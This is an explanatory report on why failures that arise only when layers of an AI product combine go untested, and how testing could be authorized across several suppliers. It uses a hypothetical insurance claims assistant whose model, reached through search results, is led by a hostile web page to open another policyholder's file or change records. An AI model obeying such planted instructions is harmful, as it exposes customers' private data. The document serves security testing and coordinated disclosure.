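Researchers found the Copilot flaw before attackers did, and it was the only one of the three cases in which a single company controlled all the layers involved. That fits the idea that divided authority leaves failures for attackers to find. But three cases are very weak evidence, especially since only the two breaches began with stolen access.

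### Is the combination really the problem?

The case for worrying about permission rests on four claims:

- Some failures exist only in the combination of layers.
- Separate tests of the layers miss them.
- No party can authorize a test of the combination.
- These failures therefore go untested.

The claim that some failures occur only when components are combined is well supported. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that complex systems often fail when individually safe features conflict. It argues that the risks of AI agents come less from individual tool calls than from how tools, data and context combine. Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) says that flaws in ordinary software also often emerge "at the seams where components interact".

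*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated scan of 10,121 MCP servers, the programs that connect models to outside tools. The scanner found 90,200 tools on them, and the problems it reported often came from unsafe combinations of ordinary tools, not from a coding error in one of them. The paper notes that its figures describe the scanner's reports, not confirmed flaws.

The scanner looked at combinations of tools within a single server, which usually has one owner. That owner could probably have authorized a test of most of the reported combinations. So the scan supports the claim that combinations fail, but provides little evidence about combinations that nobody can authorize a tester to attack.

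### How much do separate tests miss?

A test of one layer can't trigger a failure that needs two, but it can find conditions that contribute to the failure. Reading the software company's configuration can show that the assistant's login opens every file, and connecting the model to a mock database can show whether it obeys hostile text. A person with both results could predict, without attacking the finished product, that the assistant might open a neighbor's file. But the two results may belong to different companies that haven't shown each other their reports.

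Failures get harder to predict as the number of tools grows. *Agent Smith in Action* explains that a model or user chooses the order of the tools while the product is running, and that one tool's output may reach another through a file or the conversation. A reviewer who reads the code won't find a complete list of those connections.

Current test methods don't cover these sequences well. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) says existing approaches leave flaws involving several tools "largely untested in practice". *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) observes that many benchmarks still focus on attacks against the model, although much of the risk has moved to the tools and servers around it. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the methods it reviews for analyzing agents don't trace a known flaw in an open-source component through the whole system to its eventual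 effect.

Researchers who introduce a new method have a reason to emphasize what older ones miss, but the three papers agree, and they mostly describe a shortage of methods. *ChainFuzzer* is for developers who want to find flaws in agents with several tools. Many of those developers could already authorize much of the test but lacked a practical way to run it.

### Can nobody authorize the combination?

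Usually no single company can authorize testing of the whole product, so a tester has to collect several permissions. But the claim that no one can authorize it is too strong. Microsoft could authorize the Copilot research, and in Britain an insurer may be able to authorize a tester to read its own records even if the plugin vendor objects. All the companies behind the claims assistant could also agree to a test.

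Even finding the right people to ask may be hard. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. About half of the model providers mentioned AI flaws or products in their policies, and makers of AI applications did so less often.

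Application makers often don't control the models they use, so a researcher who finds a flaw may not know which company to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either pass reports on to the model provider or say which AI services they use. Their sample is mostly prominent vendors and leaves out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. The problem is probably worse among small companies that build products from other companies' models. The maker of the claims assistant seems to be one of these.

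What a vendor accepts also depends on what the researcher calls the flaw. All nine policies that mentioned access to data counted it as in scope. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, and jailbreaking in 3 of 11. If a hostile note gets the assistant to open the neighbor's file, the researcher would do better to report it as access to another customer's data than as prompt injection, though it is both.

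These numbers come from a small group of policies and concern what vendors accept in reports. A vendor may accept reports about a flaw and still forbid people from looking for it, as Anthropic does with jailbreaks.

Microsoft has moved furthest toward rewarding research across company boundaries. Since December 2025 it has offered to pay researchers who find critical flaws in other companies' code or open-source code, if the flaws directly affect its online services. Researchers can study open-source code on their own computers, but the reward doesn't give them permission to attack another company, so they still need a supplier's consent to attack its live servers.

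### Does missing permission stop people from testing?

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that legal risks had led some researchers to abandon projects, keep findings to themselves or avoid whole areas of research. It summarizes work presented in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026). Park and Thomas heard from 36 researchers in Britain and the United States who had run into legal risks, and from 8 lawyers and other professionals who support researchers. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades.

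Researchers named contract law as a risk far more often than any other, including anti-hacking laws, because their work often risked breaking the terms of service of the systems they studied. This is worrying for outside testing of layered products, because a researcher who attacks the claims assistant may have to consider five companies' terms, and one strict clause might be enough to end the project.

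The study can't show how often this happens. Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk, so researchers who never considered that risk aren't represented. Most of the incidents also can't have involved today's AI products. The study also found people who continued despite the risks, some because they felt a duty to report their findings.

Some researchers found flaws and then told nobody, for fear of legal consequences. Those failures were not untested, but the companies still couldn't fix them. One researcher described an offer of a large sum from a stranger who wanted to buy such a collection of unreported flaws, along with the researcher's silence. (The researcher says they turned it down.)

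Longpre and Appel describe a similar problem in AI in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They say that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when a flaw affects several. They are campaigning for better protection and reporting, and they don't say how many researchers do this. Telling only one developer would be especially harmful with the claims assistant. If a researcher told only the model provider about the neighbor's file, the provider might improve the model while the login that opened every file stayed as it was.

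### What happened when Microsoft widened its bounty

Microsoft's new bounty rules are the closest thing to an experiment on this question. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the company has received more than 300 additional reports since the change and paid over $800,000 for flaws that would not previously have qualified for a reward.

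For comparison, Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The newly eligible flaws therefore earned about 4% of the money. Their share of eligible reports may be below 12% (300 of 2,531), because the 300 may include reports that earned nothing.

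Neither percentage measures the effect of missing permission. Microsoft changed what it pays for, and some researchers might have found and reported the same flaws for free. The expansion also covered Microsoft's own websites and services, so an unknown share of the new reports didn't involve other companies. AI tools were also helping researchers find more flaws of every kind at the same time. The figures do suggest that researchers respond when a company widens the scope of what it pays for, but they don't show by how much.

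### Other reasons that failures go untested

The software company can sometimes find a cross-layer failure without the real product, by connecting the assistant to a copy of the search tool and a database of invented policyholders. *MCP Pitfall Lab* offers a repeatable test environment for tool servers and the agents that use them, and *ChainFuzzer* simulates hostile inputs. Tests like these could catch many cases in which a model follows instructions in a stranger's text.

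Tests with copies are less likely to catch failures that depend on the vendor's real server. An imitation database won't contain the household phone numbers that the vendor added in May, and it won't show whether the vendor's real access rules would stop the assistant from opening another insurer's records. Missing permission is most likely to leave these failures untested, along with any caused by a filter that exists only in the live product. A test with copies may also give a false alarm if the copy allows a request that the real vendor would have blocked.

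Many companies don't even run the tests they could authorize themselves. In a survey that HackerOne (2026) published in March, 94% of respondents said they were running more AI systems than a year earlier, but only 66% said they formally tested at least 61% of them. HackerOne, which sells security testing, calls the difference a 28-point gap, but subtracting the figures makes little sense because they measure different things. Still, about a third of these organizations either test less than 61% of their AI systems or can't say that they test more. Cost and haste seem more plausible as the main reasons than lack of permission, since a company can usually authorize tests of its own code and settings.

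Poor logging can hide a failure even from a tester who has every permission. Suppose a hostile page makes the assistant open a neighbor's file, but the reply in the chat window doesn't mention it. The tester would record a pass unless the software company or the plugin vendor had logged the request. After the Drift breach, Salesloft improved its logging to detect threats better. Mandiant dated the start of that intrusion to March 22, months before the August thefts, but the public summary doesn't cover whether better logs would have revealed it sooner.

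The tester also needs permission to see the vendor's logs, which the vendor can refuse to share and which may contain other customers' data. A testing agreement that lets someone attack the server but not see what it did is much less useful than it appears.

Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company never tested for a failure or tested for it and kept quiet. Piao and colleagues note that they couldn't see private bounty programs or companies' internal tests. A plugin vendor, for example, might have found the household phone number problem and fixed it without telling anyone.

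### Has anyone measured it?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of missed cross-layer failures is due to a lack of permission to test. Neither the interviews with researchers nor Microsoft's bounty figures show how many failures somebody would have found with permission.

Even a rough count of these untested failures would be difficult. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), efforts to catalog AI flaws and incidents are fragmented, with one database collecting reported harms and another collecting flaws that users submit. The public record of the Salesloft breach doesn't explain why nobody found the weakness earlier, and such records seldom do.

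A useful study could start with a few dozen finished products that their owners had already tested as far as their authority allowed. The researchers would get consent from every supplier, test each whole product and count the new failures. They would then have to exclude any failures the owner could have found with a larger budget or a copy of the layers left out of the earlier tests. Only the remaining failures would have been missed for lack of permission. The study could include only products whose suppliers were all willing to give that permission.

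## How can one test be authorized across every layer?

Before anyone can attack the whole claims assistant, the software company needs five other parties to agree: the insurer, the reseller, the model provider, the search company and the plugin vendor. The company can answer most questions about the product with fewer permissions. If it wants to know whether a hostile web page can make the assistant open a neighbor's file, for example, it can learn much of the answer from smaller tests before asking all five parties to approve a large one.

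### Six tests of the claims assistant

In the table, the assistant runs on Claude through Bedrock, and the software company has ordered every test. Synthetic records are files about invented policyholders.

| Test | Whose permission the tester needs | Where it might come from | What remains forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application's own code | The software company | The tester's contract | Following a flaw onto another company's servers |
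| The model's safeguards | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic's prior authorization and a separate agreement with AWS | Attacking Bedrock itself, or training another model on the replies |
| The hosted search tool | The search company, plus Anthropic and AWS if Claude reads the hostile page | A letter from the search company, or a private copy of its tool | Putting hostile pages where other customers' assistants could find them |
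| The plugin, with synthetic records | The plugin vendor, plus Anthropic and AWS if the attack goes through Claude | The vendor's published rules for trial accounts | Opening anything outside the trial accounts |
| The plugin, on the live service | The plugin vendor and the insurer, plus Anthropic and AWS if the attack goes through Claude | A letter for agreed dates, or a clause in the purchase contract | Other insurers' records, and anything the vendor's cloud company bans |
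| The whole product, end to end | All six companies | One test plan that each of them signs | Anything that any of them excludes |

It makes sense for the tester to start with the software company's settings, which might show within an afternoon that the assistant's login opens every file. The company can limit that login's access without anyone else's permission. But a hostile page could still get the assistant to change the policyholder's own phone number, so the company also needs to know whether Claude follows instructions on such pages. The tester can check this by connecting Claude to imitation tools and showing it a few hundred hostile pages. Anthropic and AWS both restrict such attacks, so the company should get an answer from each before the tester sends the first page.

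Testing the search tool shows whether the hostile sentence reaches the model. A tool that returns a summary, or only the first few paragraphs of a page, may drop it. With synthetic records, the tester chats as one invented policyholder and checks whether the vendor's server will release another one's file. On the live service, the tester repeats this with the insurer's real settings and the current version of the vendor's software.

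Only the end-to-end test shows whether a page from the real search tool leads the real model to request a file, and whether the real server releases that file. It also shows whether anyone's logs record the request.

### The arithmetic of five approvals

Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the five outside suppliers has an 80% chance of agreeing to the end-to-end test, and that each decides independently. Real suppliers may be much more or less willing. The chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the company would fail to authorize about two tests in three. To give the company an 80% chance of getting every signature, each supplier would have to agree about 96% of the time.

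The result changes a lot if the decisions are connected. If the five parties always decide the same way, perhaps because their lawyers follow the same industry custom, the chance of unanimous agreement rises to 80%. If each party objects to a different fifth of all proposals, the chance falls to zero, because every proposal has one objector.

In practice, suppliers probably tend to make the same decision, because a careful plan with invented data would reassure most of them and a plan to attack live records would worry most of them. A supplier may also sign more readily after seeing other companies' signatures. If so, when each supplier agrees 80% of the time, the chance that they all agree is higher than 33%.

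With a standing permission, a party doesn't have to decide on each test. If two of the five already allow the test in their published rules, only three have to decide, and the chance that all three agree is 0.8³, or about 51%. Microsoft's testing rules give a standing permission for its own AI services. The other parties can't override a standing ban. If the insurer's phone line runs on Connect, where AWS supports no customer penetration tests, letters from everybody else won't authorize a penetration test of that line.

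Every vendor that lists a connector in Anthropic's directory gives Anthropic standing permission to test. By default, Anthropic only scans each new connector automatically for compliance with its policies, though the review for its "verified" label includes a hands-on test. An automatic scan of the connector is very unlikely to find the claims assistant's overly broad login, because that login exists only in the software company's product.

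A directory could ask vendors to extend the same permission to application owners who use their connectors, perhaps only for sample accounts. The software company would then need to request one fewer letter.

### Stand-ins for the suppliers' services

A stand-in is a copy of a supplier's service that the software company runs itself. For the plugin, it could be a small program that answers the assistant's requests as the vendor's server would, using invented files. No request reaches the vendor, so the vendor has nothing to authorize unless its terms restrict imitating its service. Permission from the model provider and the reseller still matters if the hostile text goes to the real model.

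With a stand-in for the vendor's server, the tester can run an attack a thousand times overnight, change one sentence and run it again. Few vendors would welcome that on a live server. The company can also build two versions of the customer database, one that releases any file and one that releases only the current policyholder's. If the assistant requests a neighbor's file in 4 runs out of 100, the permissive version leaks four files and the strict version leaks none. This tells the company how often the model requests the wrong file in that test, but not which version the vendor's real server resembles.

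The vendor then only has to answer whether its server would release this file to this login. It could check its own settings, or let the tester send one request from a trial account. A vendor that would never agree to a week of attacks might agree to either. But a stand-in will still miss flaws in any feature that nobody thought to copy.

### Trial accounts and sample data

Some vendors offer editions of their software that testers can use. Salesforce, for example, tells researchers to use a Trial or Developer Edition whenever one is available. It promises not to take legal action against people who follow its disclosure policy, which forbids accessing data that isn't theirs.

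This promise is harder to rely on when testing an AI product. Salesforce's Agent Integration Protocols, last updated on June 30, 2026, forbid AI agents to test its systems for vulnerabilities without its express authorization. These rules would apply to the claims assistant if the insurer kept its records in Salesforce. A tester who used the assistant to probe a Developer Edition could argue that the disclosure policy gives that authorization. But that policy also forbids testers to breach any agreement to find a flaw, and the protocols are part of the agreement for using Salesforce's APIs. The tester should ask Salesforce to confirm in writing that the invitation covers tests run through an agent.

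Vendors with no public test program may still have the sample account they set up for Anthropic's reviewers. OpenAI also requires a demo account that its reviewers can log into without further setup. The software company could ask to use either account.

A trial account can show how the vendor's real software responds to a forbidden request, which a stand-in can't. But it won't automatically have the insurer's settings. If an administrator at the insurer once gave the assistant access to every file, the tester has to copy that mistake into the trial account to see its effect. Nor can a trial account show whether the assistant could reach another insurer's records on the live service.

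### One plan for everyone to sign

Even if five companies each issue a valid authorization letter, the letters together may not permit a usable test. For example, the model provider might approve two weeks in March, the plugin vendor might allow testing only on weekends, and the search company might accept 200 test requests a day. The tester could test the whole product on only four days, with at most 800 searches in total. If the reseller's letter covered only April, the tester couldn't test the whole product at all.

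The software company can avoid this by writing one plan and asking each company to approve it for its own layer. Besides the scope, dates and methods that any testing agreement covers, the plan would need to state:

- the accounts and invented records that the tester will use;
- the largest number of requests to each company;
- the events that require the tester to stop;
- the person at each company who can halt the test;
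- the companies that will see the logs and the findings.

The wording matters because some permissions are narrow. If the assistant ran on an OpenAI model, for example, the plan would have to match the conditions of OpenAI's exception exactly. The company should also request all the approvals at once. If each takes two weeks, getting five one after another will take ten weeks, and a supplier may release a new version in the meantime.

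The stopping rule is easier to follow if the tester targets only fictional policyholders. The insurer could add two to its live records and ask the tester to start from one and try to reach the other's file. A successful attack would then open a fictional file, though the tester still can't guarantee that the assistant won't open a real policyholder's file instead.

Suppliers may also want to know whether the tester is competent. OWASP (2026), which publishes security guidance, has written criteria for choosing companies and tools that red-team AI. The criteria cover both simple chatbots and agents that call tools, and they help buyers recognize superficial "jailbreak-only" services. A software company that used them could show a hesitant supplier why it chose its tester. But even a tester who meets the criteria needs the suppliers' permission.

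A jointly approved test can reveal failures that arise only in the live product. But it is a poor way to find out whether anyone would notice a real attack, because all six companies know the dates and somebody at each is probably watching.

### Testing rights in the purchase contract

A company that expects to test repeatedly could ask for permission when it buys the service, much as large financial firms in the EU must do with some of their suppliers. Its contract with the plugin vendor might allow a test once a year and after any major change to either company's product. The vendor might also agree to provide a trial account, give the tester that account's logs, and not suspend the account for anything in the agreed plan. The vendor would have to seek matching permission from its own cloud company.

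The main advantage over a single letter is the right to test again. A tester who examined the assistant in March and returned in June could find the household phone numbers that the vendor added in May.

Getting a large supplier to agree to the clause is difficult. Anthropic says it may tailor its use restrictions for certain government customers, but a small insurance software company has much less to offer than they do. The insurer, or a group of insurers that use the same assistant, could help by making purchases conditional on testing rights. Even then, the clause would bind only the company that signed it.

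A vendor that refuses to authorize a test may offer evidence of its own testing. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, describes the tests and their scope but not the flaws they found. The summary refers customers to a SOC 2 report, which contains an outside assessment of how Salesforce manages and resolves vulnerabilities. Such documents can show a buyer whether the vendor's testers looked at the relevant service, but not whether they tried a particular attack or what happened. No vendor's report will cover a mistake in the buyer's own login.

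### Pooled tests

The plugin vendor could also hire one tester on behalf of several customers, as EU rules already allow for financial firms. The tester could then test the boundary between customers. If two insurers take part, each can agree to let the tester try to reach its sample records from the other's account, which neither insurer could authorize alone.

A pooled test provides much less information about any one customer's product. The tester would learn whether the vendor's server keeps insurers apart, but might never see the web page, the instructions and the login that together cause the claims assistant to fail.

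### Safe harbors that cover one another

Contracts and test plans help hired testers. To protect independent researchers, every company behind the assistant would have to publish a safe harbor, because a company that adopts HackerOne's statement can't authorize research on anyone else's systems. The companies could agree to honor their safe harbors even when an attack arrives through another participant's product.

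HackerOne's statement would need some additions to authorize one test across every layer. It covers AI systems, and the plugin vendor's database may not count as one, so the vendor would also have to protect ordinary security research. Because the statement protects only reported research, a researcher who got a web page to open a neighbor's file would have to report it to every company whose layer was involved.

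Vendors' confidentiality rules make it difficult to authorize one test across every layer. OnePlan requires testers to agree not to tell any third party about a valid flaw until OnePlan says it has fixed it. Salesforce likewise asks people not to share unresolved flaws with third parties. A researcher who reports a flaw to one company to qualify for its protection could therefore lose another company's protection. Reciprocal safe harbors would have to name the other participating companies as parties the researcher may tell.

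If the companies solved this, they would hear from people none of them would have thought to hire. The testing would still be incomplete, because an independent researcher would probably have no trial account or access to the logs, and would have to stop on reaching a real policyholder's file.

### Why vendors refuse

Harm to other customers is the most serious reason for a vendor to refuse a test. AWS refuses penetration tests of Amazon Connect, but its procedure for load tests on the same service shows how a vendor can manage the risk. AWS asks for a detailed plan, then checks whether the test could affect anyone else or look like abuse. If it sees a possible impact, it may ask the customer to send the traffic from a separate account or region.

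A plugin vendor could use the same procedure for hostile prompts. If the test used sample records and limited the number of requests, it would usually strain a server less than a load test would. But the prompts might cause the assistant to delete or overwrite files, so the vendor could require a login that cannot change anything outside the sample.

Vendors also worry that they won't be able to tell a test from an attack. When AWS introduced its first procedure for approving penetration tests, Barr explained in *What's New in AWS Security* that such tests normally broke AWS's rules because they were "often indistinguishable from real attacks". Prior approval let AWS avoid responding to a customer's test as an attack on that customer.

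Testers can make themselves recognizable by using a dedicated account, known addresses, a phone number that someone answers and, for an OpenAI model, a separate safety identifier. Salesforce already requires agents to use credentials assigned to them and forbids developers from disguising which application is calling. But an attacker who stole the test account could pass as the tester, so the vendor should close the account when the test ends.

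A third worry is that a successful attack might expose trade secrets, such as a vendor's filters, its hidden instructions or part of a model. OpenAI, for example, forbids attempts to extract its models' protected reasoning by circumventing safeguards. A test plan can exclude such material, as Microsoft's testing rules do for model weights. The vendor's staff could search the logs and tell the tester only what happened to the test accounts, although the tester would have to trust them to report failures honestly. A confidentiality agreement with an end date would protect real secrets until it expired, and the vendor couldn't use it to hide an embarrassing flaw forever.

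### One report for several companies

If the end-to-end test succeeds, several companies need to know, each in enough detail to fix its own part. In 2025, Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 coauthors proposed a standard AI Flaw Report for this purpose. The report identifies the system, the time, the flaw, the steps that reproduce it and the policies it violates. It also has tags that help recipients decide what to fix first. For flaws in a model's output, the reporter should add how often the bad output appears. A rate such as "the assistant opened the wrong file in 4 of 100 attempts" is much more useful than a screenshot of the worst attempt.

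The group also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to the companies affected. A researcher often can't do this alone, because companies build models into products without telling the public.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the July 1 release of FLARE-AI, a working demo of the report. The reporter fills in six to 30 fields and selects the organizations that should receive the result. Zhu and colleagues say that telling a dozen organizations separately could take a researcher a day or more. But at its release, the demo delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to accept them. A reporter could download the report and send it to the others.

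*FLARE-AI*, the paper behind the tool, explains why the recipients can't simply pass reports along themselves. It compares 12 existing reporting systems and finds little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. Most of the systems record the model's name but have no standard way to record its version or how the reporter accessed it. Developers told the researchers that they need those details because Claude on Anthropic's website may behave differently from Claude inside another company's product.

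The tool would only partly help with the claims assistant. It does not yet cover flaws that spread through AI supply chains, including through API dependencies, which its makers leave to future work. Its automatic suggestions depend on the model the reporter names, so they might include Anthropic but miss the small software company whose login caused the leak. The tester would probably have to write to that company and the plugin vendor directly.

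Myers reported in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the team was talking to partners about piloting a Disclosure Coordination Center, but none appears to have opened under that name. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which already coordinates reports of ordinary software flaws, has since taken on part of that role. According to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to CERT's reporting platform, VINCE. Experts there review each report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure among the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They may well do this for a flaw in a widely used model, but seem less likely to do it for a bad login in one insurance chatbot.

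### Who has to fix the flaw?

When a web page gets the assistant to open a neighbor's file, at least four companies could do something about it.

| Company | What it could change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software company | Give each chat a login that opens only that policyholder's file | A hostile page could change the policyholder's own record |
| The model provider | Train the model to ignore instructions in web pages | Some hostile pages would still work |
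| The search company | Remove text that addresses AI models | Hostile notes in the customer records would still reach the model |
| The plugin vendor | Check which policyholder each request is for | A hostile page could change the policyholder's own record |

Each of them could also blame another. The plugin vendor and the search company could point out that their services worked as designed. The model provider could say that no customer should rely on a model to guard its files, and the software company could say that it paid for a model with safeguards.

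Suppliers' terms settle some of this. Salesforce requires agents to access only the minimum data they need, so if it were the plugin vendor, it could say the overly broad login broke its rules. The software company might answer that an assistant for every policyholder needs every file, but that answer is weak because each chat needs only one. Anthropic requires vendors in its directory to "address issues within reasonable timeframes", but the vendor makes that commitment to Anthropic, so the software company may have no way to enforce it.

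A test plan can settle in advance who responds first and who makes the permanent repair. The software company should act first, whoever is at fault, because it can disconnect the plugin or restrict the login's permissions the same day. The plan could then assign the permanent repair to a company that can prevent the failure regardless of what the model outputs, which here means the software company or the plugin vendor. Better training would help only by lowering the failure rate. If the model failed once in 1,000 attempts instead of 4 times in 100, an attacker who tried 10,000 times would still get about ten files.

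### Who may publish it?

If every company insists on silence until its own repair is finished, the slowest one decides when the public finds out. The software company might narrow its login in a day, while the model provider needs six months to train a better model. The narrower login would protect the neighbor's file, and the software company could reasonably call the flaw fixed. But other products that use the same model might still be exposed, and their owners would want to know. The model provider would still have a good reason to ask for time, because publishing the attack would also teach it to people who want to use it.

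When Salesforce has a flaw in its own products, it first warns the customers who must take action, then tells the public. The companies behind the claims assistant could sensibly follow the same order, then let the tester publish on an agreed date even if one repair is late. If a company still objected, the tester could leave out the text of the attack.

CERT could also take some of the decision away from the companies because, according to Carnegie Mellon University, its staff can issue public identification numbers and notes about a flaw. The staff need to know early if the reporter plans to publish. Among the 12 systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey, only CERT and Google ask about this on their forms.

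The plan should let the tester tell the insurer about a leak immediately, without waiting for the publication date, even if the plugin vendor's rules would otherwise treat the insurer as a third party. If the test opened a real policyholder's file by mistake, data-protection law may require the insurer to report that within days, and a confidentiality clause can't remove that duty.
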